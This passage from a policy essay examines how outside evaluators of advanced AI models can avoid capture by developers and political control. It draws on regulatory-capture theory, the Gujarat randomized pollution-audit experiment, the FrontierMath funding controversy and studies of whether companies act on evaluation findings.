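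Advanced AI has very few producers, so it fits this description well. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Under Stigler's theory, a test that is expensive for start-ups would protect the companies that designed it. The proposal's details, including the test's cost, are therefore worth checking, though this is not evidence that the companies want to shut anyone out.

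Capture can also happen without lobbying. An evaluator that gets most of its information and many of its staff from developers will tend to see problems as the developers describe them. People who work with an industry for years may also come to share its outlook. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because he predicted that the older it got, the more it would take the "railroad view of things".

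### A stricter standard of proof

Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as evidence that the railways captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. They compare such reasoning to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them argue a few days earlier, when the argument only makes him a suspect.

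Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that somebody could show the claim to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

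Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the case against the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest in America, and they have doubts even about that. A later critic in ProMarket similarly complains that Stigler claimed far more than he had shown when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule."

Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes the regulation worse, but the public still gets some benefit from it. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. An AI evaluator that skipped a few embarrassing tests but reported the rest accurately would probably be weakly captured.

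*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of AI testing, alleges that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be. Shared staff and funding make this plausible. To prove it, the critic would still need to identify a test or finding that changed in a company's favour and trace the change to the company. The reported halt to the American center's publications doesn't show company influence, since the instruction reportedly came from White House officials.

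Carpenter and Moss accept that activists and unions, like companies, can capture regulation and use it for their own ends. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear a catastrophe from AI. That charge needs the same three kinds of evidence.

Carpenter and Moss admit that the standard, because it requires intent, misses an agency that has gradually adopted the industry's way of thinking without anyone pushing it to. The standard is more useful for making an accusation than for designing an institution, since a designer can sensibly guard against a conflict of interest before it has done any harm.

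### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such precautions work comes from audits of factory pollution in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures pollutants in the air and waste water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

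They took all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and put about half into the new system at random. The other half carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
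- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system and found that its reports were badly wrong. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

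Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Better auditors can't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if their most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

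The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it. Honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to lead to such a threat.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had no comparison group for the bonus alone. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors.

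### What carries over to AI testing

Of the measures used in Gujarat, separating the tester's pay from the results is the easiest to apply to AI testing. A developer shouldn't choose its tester or be able to pay less for a bad report, and nothing about AI makes that harder to arrange than it was there.

Backchecks could work even better for AI models than for pollution, which changes from day to day. A second evaluator can run the same model on the same questions, provided the developer keeps that version available. Unannounced tests of a model's public version, like the comparison suggested earlier for Google's enclave, could also serve as backchecks.

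Rechecking a sample of tests is less likely to expose dishonesty when there are few tests. A Gujarat auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one of them backchecked. If an AI evaluator published three dishonest reports a year and somebody repeated the tests for one report in five, all three would go unchecked about half the time. With so few reports, a second team would have to repeat the tests for most of them.

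Random assignment suits AI testing less well than it suited pollution audits in Gujarat, where between 34 and 42 audit firms all measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Only a few organisations can test an advanced model for hacking or biological risks, and a team that is good at one may be useless at the other. If only two testers are qualified, a developer can stay on good terms with both. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

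Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and an agreed way to measure it. AI evaluators often disagree about what to measure, so a bonus for matching another team's result could reward shared mistakes. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, whereas neither the American center nor the British institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

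Private funding can affect a hidden test even when no one falsifies a score. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems announced in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI's contract barred the group from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission.

Epoch AI received permission to disclose the funding shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the benchmark. It then disclosed the funding but still didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying. After they and other researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

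OpenAI had commissioned and owned all 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test, an advantage its competitors lacked.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had also promised verbally not to train on the material. There is no evidence that it broke this promise, but a verbal promise is weak protection for a test that people use to compare the funder with its rivals. A company can also benefit without training on the problems, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

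The set of 50 problems was meant to be the safeguard, but *bruce's Shortform*, a series of posts by bruce on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it didn't exist yet when an Epoch AI researcher cited it as one. The set is also so small that it would probably miss a modest unfair advantage, though it could expose a large one. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could make its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 differ by up to about 13 percentage points.

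Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. This fixes the secrecy but doesn't change who owns the existing benchmark problems, and Epoch AI was already working on harder ones for OpenAI.

Such funding extends beyond one benchmark. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. These figures cover only what the organisations disclosed.

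### Whether companies act on the results

An independent finding does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence of what companies did in response to such findings. It extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

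The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards, and 179 of them met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for specific responses that the companies had publicly linked to those findings, such as new safeguards or restrictions on access, and found no adequate response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

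Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems quietly, or improved a safeguard without naming the evaluator who found the weakness. The institutes also share results in confidence before release, which encourages this kind of unrecorded repair. The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a problem was fixed quietly or not fixed at all. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those for food, drugs and finance.

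Leading AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see more of their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. It adds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. To produce evidence, an evaluator needs at least a known version of the model, enough time to repeat surprising results, and permission to publish what it finds.

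### Laws and money

A statute could guarantee that access. It could also address capture and political control by protecting the evaluator's director from dismissal without cause and barring the agency that tests a product from also being its main buyer. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing American laws on procurement and government performance already provide the authority for more rigorous evaluation. But officials who dislike testing can leave a general power unused, so a specific duty would be safer. The drawback is that a legislature that writes today's tests into law may take years to replace them.

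Some laws also leave auditors' conflict of interest in place. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The revenue threshold spares small companies the expense, which partly addresses Stigler's worry about new entrants. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false reports in Gujarat.

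Multi-year funding mainly helps an evaluator keep operating. It also makes political control harder, because an unhappy minister can't cut the budget the next year. But a government would also find it harder to stop paying for an evaluator that did bad work.

An industry levy would spare taxpayers and could provide steadier money than yearly grants. The American center's $10 million budget, split among five large developers, would cost each $2 million a year. The law would have to set the amount by a formula and make payment compulsory, so that no company could withhold its share after a bad result. Even then, a levy based on revenue would give the evaluator a reason to want the industry to grow. Gujarat offers no evidence on this, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

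### Assignment and publication

Random assignment of testers is meant to prevent capture by stopping developers from choosing a lenient one. Because so few organisations are qualified, a government could instead use random selection within an institute, either to pick staff for each model or to decide which results a second team will repeat. This would sacrifice some expertise, since a team that knows a company's models well would often have to hand over to one that doesn't. More people would also need to see the hidden questions.

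Requiring the evaluator to publish its results after a fixed delay, say 90 days, would help protect it from both companies and politicians. The delay would give a developer time to fix a weakness before criminals read about it. The evaluator would also have to list every test it started, or an official could avoid publication by stopping a test early. Printing the company's reply beside each result would deal with part of the problem the Belfer Center found.

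Some findings about weapons or hacking would still be dangerous after 90 days, so the duty to publish would need an exception. A court or legislative committee would be a better judge of when to grant it than the officials who want secrecy, because the duty means little if those officials can grant the exception themselves. Where testing is voluntary, a company might also refuse to take part if it knew the results would certainly be published. A duty to publish therefore works best with a legal right of access.

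### Checking the hidden data

An outside audit of the hidden data addresses biased selection and mistakes, such as the labelling errors Parker suspected in NIST's face recognition tests but couldn't check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions.

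The auditors would need to see only a sample of the items. If they checked 300 drawn at random and found no wrong answers, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true error rate was below about 1%. They could do this on the evaluator's premises and take no copies away. The main drawback is a greater risk of contamination, because every auditor will have seen some of the questions and might later work for a developer. Qualified auditors are also scarce, for the same reason qualified testers are.

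Replication by a second country is the strongest protection against political control, since a government can silence its own evaluator but not another country's. It also helps testing continue if one of the two evaluators loses its funding. It protects much less against capture, because both evaluators would probably depend on the same few companies for access. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two institutes can work together, but replication would require each to run its own tests and be free to publish without the other's consent.

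Having institutes in two countries test the same model would roughly double the cost in staff and computing, and a company might object to giving an unreleased model to a foreign government. The institutes could also get different results because they used different settings, such as how long they let the model work, so both would have to publish their settings. They should keep separate sets of hidden questions so that a leak in one country doesn't spoil the test in both.
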